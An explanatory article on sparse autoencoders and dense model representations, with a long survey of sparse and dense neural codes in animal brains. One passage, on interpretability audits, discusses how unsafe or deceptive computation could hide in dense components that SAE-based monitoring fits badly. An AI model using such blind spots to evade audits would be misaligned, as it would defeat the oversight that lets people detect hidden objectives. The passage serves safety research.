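# What sparse autoencoders miss when a model's representations are partly dense

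## Sparse autoencoders and what "dense" means

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to describe the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model. This state is a long list of unlabelled numbers. The SAE rewrites the list as a sum of a few items from a dictionary of thousands or millions, and researchers hope each item will stand for something a person can recognise, such as French text, a famous bridge or a security hole in a piece of code. This works best for things that are absent most of the time. Some of what a language model represents is present on almost every word, or varies in many ways at once, and this dense part is hard to express as a sum of a few items. Safety researchers now use SAEs to look for signs of danger inside models, so it matters how much of a model is dense and where that part ends up.

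### Features as directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a transformer (the design behind most language models) keeps a vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. An activation is the set of numbers the network holds at one layer for one token. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, a residual stream activation has 768 numbers.

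Individual neurons, meaning single coordinates of an activation, are mostly hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic and have turned instead to directions, which can run at any angle to the neurons. Under the linear representation hypothesis, each feature, meaning a property of the input that the model represents, has its own direction, and an activation is roughly a sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present.

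A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly needs many more features than that. Under the superposition hypothesis, the network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. This causes interference, because a reading along one direction also picks up a little of every feature that overlaps with it. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to pass five features through two dimensions. When every feature was active on every input, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. As features became rarer, the network stored more of them.

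Why rarity helps is easiest to see in an example from Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Two features $f_1$ and $f_2$ are each either 0 or 1, and each is on with probability $p$, independently of the other. They share a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. A decoder that takes the positive part of $h$ as $f_1$ and the negative part as $f_2$ makes no mistake as long as at most one feature is on. When both are on, $h$ is zero and the pair looks exactly like nothing at all. This happens with probability $p^2$, and since each feature has variance $p(1-p)$, the decoder recovers a share

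$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

of each feature's variance. For features that are on 1% of the time, that is 99%. For features that are on half the time, it is zero.

Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering long sparse vectors from short ones, gives a general version. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of dimensions needed for $N$ possible features, with at most $K$ active at once, as $K \log(N/K)$, up to a constant factor. For a million features, this expression is about 920 when 100 are active at a time. When 100,000 are active, it rises to about 230,000, and sharing dimensions no longer saves much.

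### How the autoencoder works

Compressed sensing assumes that someone already knows the directions. For a trained language model nobody does, so the SAE has to learn the directions and the values together, from a large sample of activations. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer vector $z$, and its decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

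ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one direction in the dictionary, and each entry of $z$ is the value of the matching latent. The word "latent" is deliberately neutral, because researchers have to establish case by case whether a latent corresponds to a feature of the model.

Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

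The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which discourages activity, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the first. The SAE could lower this penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every $z_i$ and doubling the length of every dictionary direction. Fixing the directions at unit length prevents this.

As a side effect, the L1 penalty pulls all active values towards zero, including the correct ones. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with the TopK rule, which replaces the penalty by keeping the $k$ largest latents and setting the rest to zero. Another common design, JumpReLU, gives each latent its own learned threshold and penalises the number of active latents instead of the size of their values.

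The encoder in all these designs is little more than one matrix multiplication and a cut-off. Bricken and colleagues chose a weak encoder partly because a stronger one might recover features that the language model itself cannot read. But Klindt and colleagues cite a proof that such an encoder cannot recover features as well as compressed sensing allows, so an SAE can fit an activation badly even when the activation is a sum of only a few features.

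In a toy example, activations have two coordinates, and the dictionary holds three unit-length directions, $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$. The encoder scores each latent by the dot product of the activation with that latent's direction, all biases are zero, and TopK keeps one latent. For the activation $(3, 4)$, the scores are 3, 4 and 5, so TopK keeps the latent for $d_3$ with value 5, and $5 \times (0.6, 0.8)$ reconstructs $(3, 4)$ exactly. The sum $3d_1 + 4d_2$ is also exact, but it uses two latents, and its L1 penalty would be $7\lambda$ instead of $5\lambda$. For the activation $(3, 1)$, the scores are 3, 1 and 2.6, so TopK keeps only the latent for $d_1$, and the reconstruction $(3, 0)$ loses the second coordinate.

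| Activation | Active latent | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | $d_3$, value 5 | (3, 4) | 0 |
| (3, 1) | $d_1$, value 3 | (3, 0) | 1 |
| (3, 0) | $d_1$, value 3 | (3, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 4) | $d_2$, value 4 | (0, 4) | 0 |

Three standard measures follow from a table like this. L0 is the average number of latents active per token, here 1. The activation density of a latent is the fraction of tokens on which it is active: 50% for $d_1$ and 25% for each of the others. The densities always add up to L0, so a latent that is active very often uses up a large share of a small budget. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the reconstruction error with the spread of the activations around their mean $\bar{x}$. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, write it as

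$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

In the toy case, the squared errors add up to 1 and the squared distances from the mean add up to 19.5, so the FVU is about 0.05 and the SAE explains about 95% of the variance.

Real dictionaries are far sparser. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model of early 2024. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token. In the largest dictionary, 65% of latents never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, and the rest were active on average on at most about 1 token in 40,000. These SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance, so their FVU was 0.35 or below.

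FVU weighs errors by their size, but a small error may affect the language model's predictions more than a large one. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the output of a 16-million-latent SAE, the model's predictions were only about as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

### Sparse over neurons, sparse over directions

Neuroscientists had used the words "sparse" and "dense" for decades before anyone trained an SAE on a language model. They usually measure a population's coding level, which is the average fraction of its neurons that are active at once. SAE researchers instead count the active directions in a learned dictionary, so a representation can be sparse by one measure and dense by the other.

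Suppose four neurons carry four features along these directions:

$$a = \tfrac12(1,1,1,1), \quad b = \tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1), \quad c = \tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1), \quad e = \tfrac12(1,-1,-1,1)$$

All four have unit length and stand at right angles to one another. On an input where only the first feature is present, with value 2, the activation is $2a = (1, 1, 1, 1)$. Every neuron is active, so a neuroscientist would call the code as dense as it can be, yet a dictionary of these directions needs one entry to describe it. Now take an input where all four features are present with value 1. The activation is $a + b + c + e = (2, 0, 0, 0)$: one active neuron and four active directions. (The minus signs rule this out as a literal model of firing rates, which cannot fall below zero, but the residual stream has no such limit.)

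Shi and colleagues make a related point with two neurons. If each of two features has its own neuron, rotating the code by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, but the feature directions remain perpendicular and no information is lost. Mixed responses therefore don't prove superposition. Similarly, a high coding level in a brain area doesn't by itself show that a short sum of directions would describe that area badly.

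The count over directions depends on the dictionary. With the four neuron axes added to the dictionary above, $(2, 0, 0, 0)$ also needs only one entry. A wider dictionary can make more activations look sparse, but Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide one could match any activation with a single latent and would reveal no structure.

### Three meanings of "dense"

In the SAE literature "dense" can describe a latent, a direction or a whole component of an activation.

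A dense latent is a dictionary entry that is active on a large fraction of tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) sets the threshold at 10%, which is thousands of times the average density in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary. Density in this sense is a property of a trained SAE, so a dense latent could in principle be an accident of training, although Sun and colleagues argue that many correspond to something real in the model.

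A dense direction is a direction in the language model's activation space along which the activation's value is far from zero on nearly every token. It exists whether or not anyone has trained an SAE on the model. Position in the text is a plausible example. Sun and colleagues observe that a model has to track how far it is into a sentence to predict the full stop, and that this information is relevant at every token. Because latents cannot be negative, an SAE often represents a dense direction with an antipodal pair, two latents with nearly opposite directions, one for positive values and one for negative values. If the value is positive on half the tokens and negative on the other half, the dense direction appears in the dictionary as two latents, each with a density near 50%.

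A few enormous values can produce the same variance as many moderate ones, so a direction can carry most of the variance without being dense. Delisle and Tan report models in which up to 99.9% of the variance lies along the first principal component (PC1), the single direction of greatest variation. The cause is massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates, often at particular tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, PC1's share falls from 97% to 3% when they leave out the first position of each text, so one token per text accounts for its large share. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share stays at 99.7% without that position. A large share of variance is a reason to check whether a direction is dense, but checking requires looking at the values token by token.

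The remaining meaning concerns many dimensions at once. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, model an activation as

$$x = \sum_i w_i\, y_i + \mathrm{Dense}(x)$$

where the $y_i$ are feature directions and only a few of the weights $w_i$ are non-zero. $\mathrm{Dense}(x)$ is whatever does not fit into a low-dimensional linear subspace. It might be random noise, or features that the model stores in some non-linear way. A single dense direction does not count, since a line is a subspace of one dimension and an SAE can cover it with a latent or two. For a component that spreads over hundreds of dimensions there is no such remedy. Draw a random vector in 1,000 dimensions and compare it with 16,000 random dictionary directions: the best match typically accounts for less than 2% of the vector's squared length, and the next few add about as little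 each. Most of such a component ends up in the reconstruction error, where no latent represents it. The phrase "dense component", used broadly, takes in both this many-dimensional part and the values along dense directions.

### What an audit would need

An audit is an investigation of a model for hidden objectives, deception or other unsafe behaviour. An SAE gives auditors a long list of candidate concepts that nobody had to name in advance, and shows which ones are active while the model works. Bricken and colleagues listed monitoring for particular features among the uses of a good decomposition. Templeton and colleagues later found latents in Claude 3 Sonnet related to lying, power-seeking and backdoors in code, but warned against reading too much into them, because a model can represent lies without telling any. Finding no suspicious latent active is reassuring only to the extent that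 the dictionary captures the relevant computation, and the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries left as much as a third of the variance unexplained. Some of that remainder is probably noise, and some is probably rare features that a larger dictionary would capture. The question is whether some unsafe computation could also be dense, so that the dictionary fits it badly and leaves it in the unexplained variance or in dense latents that auditors cannot interpret.

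## Where brains use sparse codes and where they use dense ones

Brains use both sparse and dense codes. Cells that store smells or personal memories are silent most of the time, while many cells in the cerebellum, the visual cortex and the face areas of monkeys change their firing with almost every stimulus. SAEs grew out of a model of the visual cortex, and neuroscientists have argued for decades about how much of the brain that model describes.

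### Measuring sparseness

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and a neuron's firing rate is its number of spikes per second. Population sparseness describes how few neurons respond to one stimulus. Lifetime sparseness describes how few stimuli one neuron responds to. The usual formula serves for both:

$$S = \frac{1 - \left(\sum_i r_i/n\right)^2 \big/ \sum_i \left(r_i^2/n\right)}{1 - 1/n}$$

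For population sparseness, $r_i$ is the firing rate of neuron $i$ of $n$ during a single stimulus. For lifetime sparseness, it is the rate of a single neuron during stimulus $i$ of $n$. $S$ is 0 when all the rates are equal and 1 when only one is above zero. If a fraction $a$ of a large population fires at the same rate and the rest is silent, $S$ is about $1 - a$, so a coding level of 5% gives a population sparseness of about 0.95.

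Population sparseness and lifetime sparseness can differ sharply. Suppose one neuron in a population of 100 fires at the same rate to every stimulus and the other 99 never fire. Population sparseness is 1 for each stimulus, but the active neuron's lifetime sparseness is 0. In an SAE, L0 corresponds to population sparseness and activation density to lifetime sparseness, so a dense latent in a dictionary with a low L0 resembles the active neuron. The two measures can also disagree in less artificial cases. *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development* notes that they correlate surprisingly poorly for some coding schemes.

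The value of $S$ also depends on the baseline firing rate. Rates of 4, 0, 0 and 0 give $S = 1$. Adding a steady background of 10 spikes per second changes the rates to 14, 10, 10 and 10, and $S$ drops to 0.03. An SAE can absorb a constant background into its decoder bias, so the second pattern may be no harder for it to encode than the first.

Electrode recordings make a brain area look denser than it is because they tend to miss neurons that rarely fire. A single electrode can detect spikes from up to about 50 micrometres away, a range that should contain around a hundred neurons, but researchers generally report fewer than ten, according to *Past, present and future of spike sorting techniques*. Tissue damage may explain part of the gap, and neurons that hardly ever fire may explain another part. In the tests in *How many neurons can we see with current spike sorting algorithms?*, the software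 that assigns spikes to neurons missed about 80% of the low-firing neurons when many neurons were present, compared with about 50% of the high-firing ones.

Calcium imaging has the opposite bias. It uses a molecule that fluoresces when calcium enters a firing cell, and it exaggerates bursts of spikes relative to single ones. Siegle, Ledochowitsch and colleagues (2021), in *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons recorded with two-photon imaging*, compared 41,578 imaged neurons with 11,030 neurons recorded by electrodes, all from the visual cortex of mice that saw the same stimuli. The electrodes found a larger share of responsive neurons, and imaging found higher lifetime sparseness. Converting the recorded spikes into simulated calcium signals removed only part of these differences. The difference between a coding level of 5% in one study and 10% in another may therefore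 come entirely from the equipment, though only a very large bias could turn 1% into 50%.

### Odours and memories

The standard example of a sparse code comes from the fruit fly. Its smell pathway leads to the Kenyon cells, about 2,000 in each half of the brain, of which roughly 5 to 10% respond to any one odour. Their responses are also short, around 1 to 10 spikes. *A single GABAergic neuron mediates feedback of odor-evoked signals* describes how the circuit limits this activity. A Kenyon cell fires only when several of its inputs are active together, and a single large neuron called APL inhibits the whole population. When experimenters weaken this inhibition, more Kenyon cells respond to each odour. *The anterior paired lateral neuron normalizes odour-evoked activity* (Prisco, Deimel and colleagues, 2021) connects the sparseness with the fly's ability to tell similar odours apart.

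The dentate gyrus in mammals is also thought to use a sparse code. It is an input stage of the hippocampus, the structure that forms new memories of events. Rodent studies that identify active cells by the genes they switch on after activity usually find only a few per cent of its main cells active in any one environment.

The best-known sparse cells come from recordings of patients with implanted electrodes. Some neurons in the human medial temporal lobe, which contains the hippocampus, fire for very different pictures of one person, such as the actress Jennifer Aniston, and sometimes for the written name as well. The experiments cannot show that each of these "concept cells" stands for only one person. Suppose a patient can recognise 10,000 people, places and things, and a cell responds to one in 200 of them, or 50 in total. In a session with 100 randomly chosen pictures, the cell would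 respond to none of them 61% of the time and to exactly one 30% of the time. When it responded at all, it would therefore usually respond to only one picture, despite having 50 preferred concepts.

Memories of single events are harder to test, because each event happens only once. Tallman, Steinmetz and Wixted (2025), in *Neuronal allocation and sparse coding of episodic memories in the human hippocampus*, analysed recordings from 55 people who had studied a list of items and later had to tell them from new ones. If a few cells each respond strongly to a few old items, the responses to old items should have a longer upper tail than the responses to new items. Recordings from 736 hippocampal neurons showed this pattern, with a skewness (a measure of how lopsided a distribution is) of 4.17 for old items and 3.05 for new ones. Removing the strongest 0.25% of responses eliminated the difference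 in the tails. That percentage is a share of neuron-item pairs, so it does not mean that 0.25% of neurons hold a memory.

The statistical evidence is weak, however. The difference within the hippocampus was not significant (p = 0.070), and the contrast with the amygdala, a neighbouring region where theory predicts no such signal, was barely significant (p = 0.049, one-tailed). The evidence was stronger for items that had raised a cell's firing when the person first saw them, with a skewness of 6.79 compared with 3.05 for new items (p = 0.004).

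### The model behind sparse autoencoders

In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field asked what a network would learn if it had to describe photographs of natural scenes with as little activity as possible. Their model writes a small image patch $I$ as a sum of basis functions $\phi_i$, each with an activity $a_i$, and minimises

$$\Big\| I - \sum_i a_i \phi_i \Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i C(a_i)$$

where the cost $C$ grows with the size of an activity. This is almost the loss of an SAE. One difference is that the model has no encoder and searches for the best activities afresh for each image. Another is that its activities can be negative, so one basis function covers both sides of a line, where an SAE needs an antipodal pair.

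After training, the basis functions looked like short edges at particular places and angles. They resembled the receptive fields of simple cells in the primary visual cortex (V1), which are the patterns of light that drive these cells. The match is impressive because the network wasn't designed to find edges. But a match in receptive field shape doesn't show that the brain's code is sparse, because a brain could have edge detectors without most of them being inactive at any given moment.

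In 2009, Pietro Berkes and colleagues recorded from V1 in awake young ferrets watching natural films and found that activity became less sparse as the animals matured. They reasoned that it should become sparser if the cortex learns to describe the world sparsely.

Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013), in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, replied that the trend depends on the starting point. They simulated a network of spiking neurons that inhibit one another and adjust their thresholds to keep a fixed average firing rate. Activity was extremely sparse at first and became less so with training when the neurons began with high thresholds and strong inhibition, but it became sparser when they began with low thresholds and weak inhibition. Both versions ended at similar levels of sparseness and matched the receptive fields of 250 macaque neurons about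 equally well.

Olshausen and Field's model behaved the same way when Zylberberg and DeWeese changed only the initial size of its basis functions. Small basis functions need large activities to rebuild an image, and the penalty on large activities switches many units off. As the functions grow during training, smaller activities are enough and more units become active. This trade-off cannot occur in an SAE with unit-length directions.

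The ferret data therefore do not refute sparse coding, but they no longer support it either, because the theory allows sparseness to rise or fall. Zylberberg and DeWeese also concede that the firing of V1 neurons becomes more correlated with age, although efficient codes are supposed to remove such redundancy. They also say it is unclear how sparse coding would explain complex cells, the other main type of neuron in V1.

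### Neurons that signal in both directions

Newer recordings suggest that many visual neurons don't stay quiet until they detect a particular feature. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) recorded 453 neurons in macaque V1 and 394 in V4, an area further along the visual pathway, while the animals looked at thousands of natural images. They trained a model of each neuron to predict its responses, then ran the model on 1.2 million photographs, far more than a monkey could view in a recording session.

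The neurons formed a continuum. Some responded strongly to a few images and hardly at all to the rest, while the non-sparse cells at the other end had a high resting rate and moved above and below it from image to image. The images that made a non-sparse cell fire least shared a feature that suppressed it, distinct from the feature that excited it. Firing increased roughly linearly from the suppressing feature to the exciting one. Neurons in mouse visual cortex behaved similarly.

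Such a neuron's value matters on nearly every image, so it is a close biological counterpart of a dense direction. Karantzas and colleagues suggest that this arrangement saves cells, because one neuron replaces two one-sided ones. It is less certain how common these neurons are. Only 52% of the V4 neurons had models accurate enough to use, compared with 98% in V1, and the researchers searched for suppressing features mainly in neurons already classed as non-sparse.

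The cerebellum was supposed to be a clear case of sparse coding. It helps coordinate movement, and it contains more than half of all the neurons in the mammalian nervous system because it has so many tiny granule cells. *Recent advances in understanding the mechanisms of cerebellar granule cell development* (Lackey, Heck and Sillitoe, 2018) describes how each granule cell has about four short dendrites, with one input apiece, and sends its output to the much larger Purkinje cells. Around 1970, David Marr and James Albus independently proposed that the granule cells recode their inputs into patterns that a Purkinje cell can easily tell apart. They expected only a small fraction of granule cells to be active at once.

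Sylvester, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Population-scale organization of cerebellar granule neuron signaling during a visuomotor behavior*, imaged 543 granule cells in six zebrafish larvae as their eyes followed moving bars. They found that a substantial part of the population was responsive at any given time. The activity of 187 cells, about a third, followed the movement closely enough to fit a simple model of its speed and direction. Some cells raised their activity and others lowered it.

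Many neurons in an area that sends input to the cerebellum fire more for movement in one direction and less for movement in the other. Only a small minority of the cerebellum's granule cells responded this way. Most responded to only one direction, or in the same way to both. The granule layer thus seems to split two-sided signals into one-sided parts that are still fairly dense, much as an SAE splits a dense direction into an antipodal pair.

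This is evidence against the Marr-Albus expectation in larval zebrafish, but a weaker test of it in mammals. The one-third figure includes every cell that responded at some point in the cycle of movements, so fewer were active at any one moment. The larvae also had only about 700 labelled granule cells on each side for 50 to 100 Purkinje cells, a much smaller expansion than in a mammal's granule layer.

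### Faces as positions on many axes

The best-studied code with many dense dimensions is the one for faces in the inferotemporal cortex, the part of a monkey's brain that recognises objects. This region contains several face patches, small areas where most cells respond more to faces than to other things. In *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, Chang and Tsao (2017) described 200 photographs of faces by their shape (the positions of landmarks such as the corners of the eyes) and their appearance (the image that remains after morphing every face to the same shape). They kept the 25 directions of greatest variation in each description, so each face became a point with 50 coordinates. Then they showed two monkeys 2,000 artificial faces from this space while recording from 205 cells in face patches.

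Each cell followed a simple rule,

$$r = c \cdot f + c_0$$

where $r$ is the firing rate, $f$ is the list of 50 coordinates, $c$ is the cell's preferred axis and $c_0$ is a constant. Moving a face along the axis raised or lowered the rate steadily. Moving it at right angles to the axis made no difference, and Chang and Tsao could construct faces that looked nothing alike but drew the same response from a given cell. On average, a cell was sensitive to about six of the 50 coordinates. With a linear readout from all 205 cells, they could pick the right face out of 40 about 75% of the time, where guessing would give 2.5%.

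The Simons Foundation's *Face Recognition Relies on Surprisingly Simple Code* (2017) describes the cells as representing faces in a 50-dimensional space. The experimenters chose the number 50, and the brain may use more or fewer dimensions. The coordinates of real faces were spread in bell curves around the average face, so almost every face has a non-zero value on almost every axis, which makes the code dense. A dictionary with one entry per face would make the code sparse, but if all 50 axes varied equally, it would need more than $10^{18}$ entries for every possible face to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with some entry.

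Earlier work had found cells in the most anterior face patch that responded to only a few individuals, which looked like a code with one cell per person. Chang and Tsao found that these cells follow the axis rule too. Such a cell fires more the further a face lies along its axis, so the few most extreme faces in any test set make it fire most, and researchers can easily mistake it for a detector of those people.

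Rossion and Taubert (2017), in a commentary on *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, deny that the paper cracks the code for recognising faces. They complain that Chang and Tsao never said what result would have counted against their account, and ask whether a space built from pictures of round fruit would have fitted the cells just as well. They add that monkeys need hundreds of trials to learn to tell individual faces apart, and that destroying the region that contains most of these cells has only a small effect on this ability. They also draw a comparison with speech. Different spoken words probably produce different patterns in a monkey's auditory cortex, but reconstructing the words from these patterns would not explain how humans understand language.

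The comparison with language is a good one, because a successful readout shows that the information is there but not whether the animal uses it. This limits what we can learn about recognition from the face code. It hardly affects the point about density, since the cells' firing varies with many properties of a face at once whether or not the monkey recognises anybody. The complaint about missing tests is also too strong, because the cells responded evenly to faces that differed only at right angles to their axes, and that result was not guaranteed.

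### Codes that change

*Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (2026) partly answers the question about fruit by showing that face cells encode faces differently from other objects. Shi, Bi and colleagues recorded from face patches while monkeys looked at 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects. They described all the pictures with the same 60 coordinates, taken from an image-recognition network, and calculated two preferred axes for each cell, one from its responses to faces and one from its responses to objects. Neither axis explained any of the variation in responses to the other category.

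Between 50 and 100 milliseconds after a face appeared, a cell's two axes pointed in similar directions, towards the region of the space where faces lie. Then, in under 20 milliseconds, the face axes changed across the whole population. In 62% of the cells in the middle face patch, the preferred direction along the two main dimensions reversed. At the same time, the cells became sensitive to finer features that distinguish one face from another. Shi, Bi and colleagues interpret this as a switch from detecting that a face is present to working out whose it is.

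Responses also became sparser across the cells during the switch, while the code came to represent more dimensions of the face. Averaging over the whole response would have hidden both changes, because it blends the two codes.

Familiarity changes the axes as well. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* (She, Benna and colleagues, 2024) compared responses to 1,000 unfamiliar monkey faces with responses to 36 that the animals had seen daily for at least a month. In two of three face patches, cells first coded both groups along the same axis, but later in the response they coded familiar faces along a different one. After this change, a linear readout trained on unfamiliar faces failed on familiar ones. Much of the memory in these patches took the form of a new direction in a population that still coded many faces, rather than a small set of cells dedicated to each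 familiar face.

Learning can also reshape a code over weeks. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) recorded 376 neurons while two macaques learned which combinations of colour and shape predicted a reward. The neurons were in the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning and following rules. A blue square or a green diamond predicted a reward, but a blue diamond or a green square did not. Neither colour nor shape alone predicted the reward, so the animals had to learn the combination, a rule called exclusive or (XOR).

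Early on, individual neurons responded to random mixtures of colour, shape and their combination, and a linear readout could recover all three. With learning, colour and shape became harder to read out, while the combination stayed as easy to read out as before. Dimensionality also fell. The stimuli varied in colour, shape and the shape's width, which was irrelevant to reward. This gives eight kinds of stimulus, which can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. The average accuracy of a linear readout over these 35 divisions fell with learning, and the share of variance along the first principal component rose from 47% to 58%. Because the electrodes moved between sessions, these are changes in the population as a whole, not in individual neurons tracked throughout.

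A code can lose dimensions without becoming sparser. The variable that came to dominate was whether a trial predicts a reward, which has a value on every trial. In SAE terms, learning replaced a mixture of many dimensions with something closer to one dense direction. A separate theory addresses how sparse a code should be for a given task.

### Grandmother cells and the localist dissent

Not everyone accepts that the brain uses dense codes. The dispute goes back to the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical neuron that responds only to one complex thing, such as a person's grandmother. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, traces the name to a joke that the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told students in 1969, about a surgeon who removed every cell that encoded a patient's mother and then moved on to grandmothers. The idea faded without being refuted, and Barwich argues that researchers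 never settled what the term meant. It was unclear, for instance, whether the cell should respond to one particular grandmother or to any grandmother, and whether it should also respond to a voice or a smell.

Rossion and Taubert call the grandmother cell a straw man that specialists in face cells never took seriously. In the same year, however, Roy defended a closely related idea, localist representation, in *The Theory of Localist Representation and of a Purely Abstract Cognitive System* (2017). He calls a representation localist if a single neuron's activity means something by itself, and distributed if that activity can only be interpreted together with the activity of other neurons. Some leading advocates of distributed representation hold that only dense codes generalise to new cases, and that the brain keeps sparse codes mainly for memories of events. Roy uses this view against them,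 arguing that there is no evidence for distributed representation at all because nobody has found a dense code anywhere in the brain. He relies on reports that only a few cortical neurons are active at any moment, and on a review which concluded that a small subset of neurons carries nearly all the information in a recorded population.

That last finding does not support sparseness, because a small informative subset is what one would expect from a dense code with few dimensions. Suppose 205 cells all respond to every face, each along its own axis in a 50-dimensional space. Ignoring noise, 50 well-chosen cells then carry all the information that the other 155 do. If each cell instead responded to only a few faces, dropping three quarters of the cells would leave many faces with no response at all.

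The claim that nobody has found dense activity was doubtful even when Roy made it. Zylberberg and DeWeese, who favour sparse coding, had already cited reports of dense activity in visual cortex, though they noted that researchers disagree about where sparse ends and dense begins. Face cells, zebrafish granule cells and the two-sided neurons in V1 and V4 have since made the claim much harder to defend. Electrode recordings overstate density because they miss quiet cells, but the zebrafish results come from calcium imaging, which tends to understate it.

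Roy's definition of localism holds up better than his claim about density, because it depends on whether a neuron can be interpreted, not on how often it fires. Dense neurons can be perfectly interpretable. A face cell's firing rate by itself gives a position along one axis, even though it doesn't identify anyone, and a granule cell that follows movement to the left is as easy to interpret as any concept cell. The untrained prefrontal cortex is harder to reconcile with Roy's view, because each neuron there responded to a random mix of colour, shape and their combination, which could be distinguished only from the activity of the whole population.

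## Why the best degree of sparseness depends on the task

Theorists expect sparse codes in brains for several reasons, not all of which imply the same degree of sparseness. Having few active neurons saves energy and helps store many memories without mixing them up. A much denser code can be better for learning to predict something that changes smoothly, such as the position of a moving hand.

### The cost of an active neuron

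Levy and Baxter (1996), in *Energy Efficient Neural Codes*, argued that a good neural code should carry as much information as possible per unit of energy, which is not the same as carrying as much information as possible. The simplest case is a noiseless neuron with two states. At each moment it is active with probability $p$, independently of all other neurons. An inactive moment costs 1 unit of energy and an active moment costs $r$ units. The average information and the average energy per moment are then

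$$H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p), \qquad E(p) = (1-p) + rp$$

If energy were free, the best choice would be $p = 1/2$, where $H$ reaches its maximum of 1 bit. To maximise $H/E$ instead, set its derivative to zero, which gives $H'E = HE'$, with $H' = \log\frac{1-p}{p}$ and $E' = r - 1$. Most of the terms cancel, leaving

$$\log p = r\log(1-p), \qquad \text{or} \qquad p = (1-p)^r$$

An event with probability $p$ carries $-\log p$ of information. At the optimum, an active moment carries $r$ times as much information as an inactive one, in proportion to the energy it uses. The optimal share of active moments is 50% for $r = 1$, about 16.5% for $r = 10$ and about 3.3% for $r = 100$. At $r = 100$, the neuron carries only 0.21 bits per moment, but it uses less than a tenth of the energy it would use at $p = 1/2$, so it carries about 2.5 times as much information per unit of energy.

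Researchers estimate $r$ by counting molecules of ATP, which cells use for energy. In *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, Lennie (2003) estimated that one spike in a human cortical neuron uses 2.4 billion ATP molecules. A strong signal of ten spikes in 200 milliseconds then uses over 100 times as much energy as keeping the neuron at rest for the same time, so the optimal fraction of active neurons is about 3%. In an earlier paper, *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, David Attwell and Simon Laughlin estimated that up to 15% of neurons could be active at once.

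The brain's energy supply may limit activity to an even lower level. From the cortex's glucose consumption, Lennie calculated that it can sustain an average of only 0.16 spikes per second per neuron, enough for one neuron in 312 to send a strong signal at any moment. When he changed all his assumptions to favor a lower energy use per spike, the average rose to 0.94 spikes per second, or about one neuron in 53. A region can exceed this average only if others are less active.

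The formula $p = (1-p)^r$ is less general than the budget because it assumes that the animal can take its time. In *Metabolically Efficient Information Processing*, Balasubramanian, Kimber and Berry distinguish leisurely exploration, where information per unit of energy is the right measure, from urgent tasks such as a cheetah's chase. In an urgent task, the best code delivers information fastest at whatever power the animal can spare. For the two-state neuron, this can mean any activity level up to 50%. They also found that noise strongly changes the best code.

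Energy use is probably one of several factors that affect how sparse a code should be. In *Design principles for cost functions in optimal sensory coding*, Koren and Panzeri (2026) compared simulated networks of spiking neurons optimised for accuracy alone with networks optimised for both accuracy and low energy use. Those optimised for accuracy alone fired only slightly more. The two kinds of network differed more in how much their responses varied from trial to trial and in the balance between excitation and inhibition.

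### Storing memories without overwriting them

An associative memory links one pattern of activity to another, so that the first can later call up the second. To form the link, the network strengthens the connections from the active input neurons to the active output neurons. If a fraction $f$ of the neurons is active on each side, it strengthens a fraction $f^2$ of all connections. That is one connection in 10,000 at 1% activity, but one in four at 50% activity, where each new memory interferes with a large part of what the network already stores.

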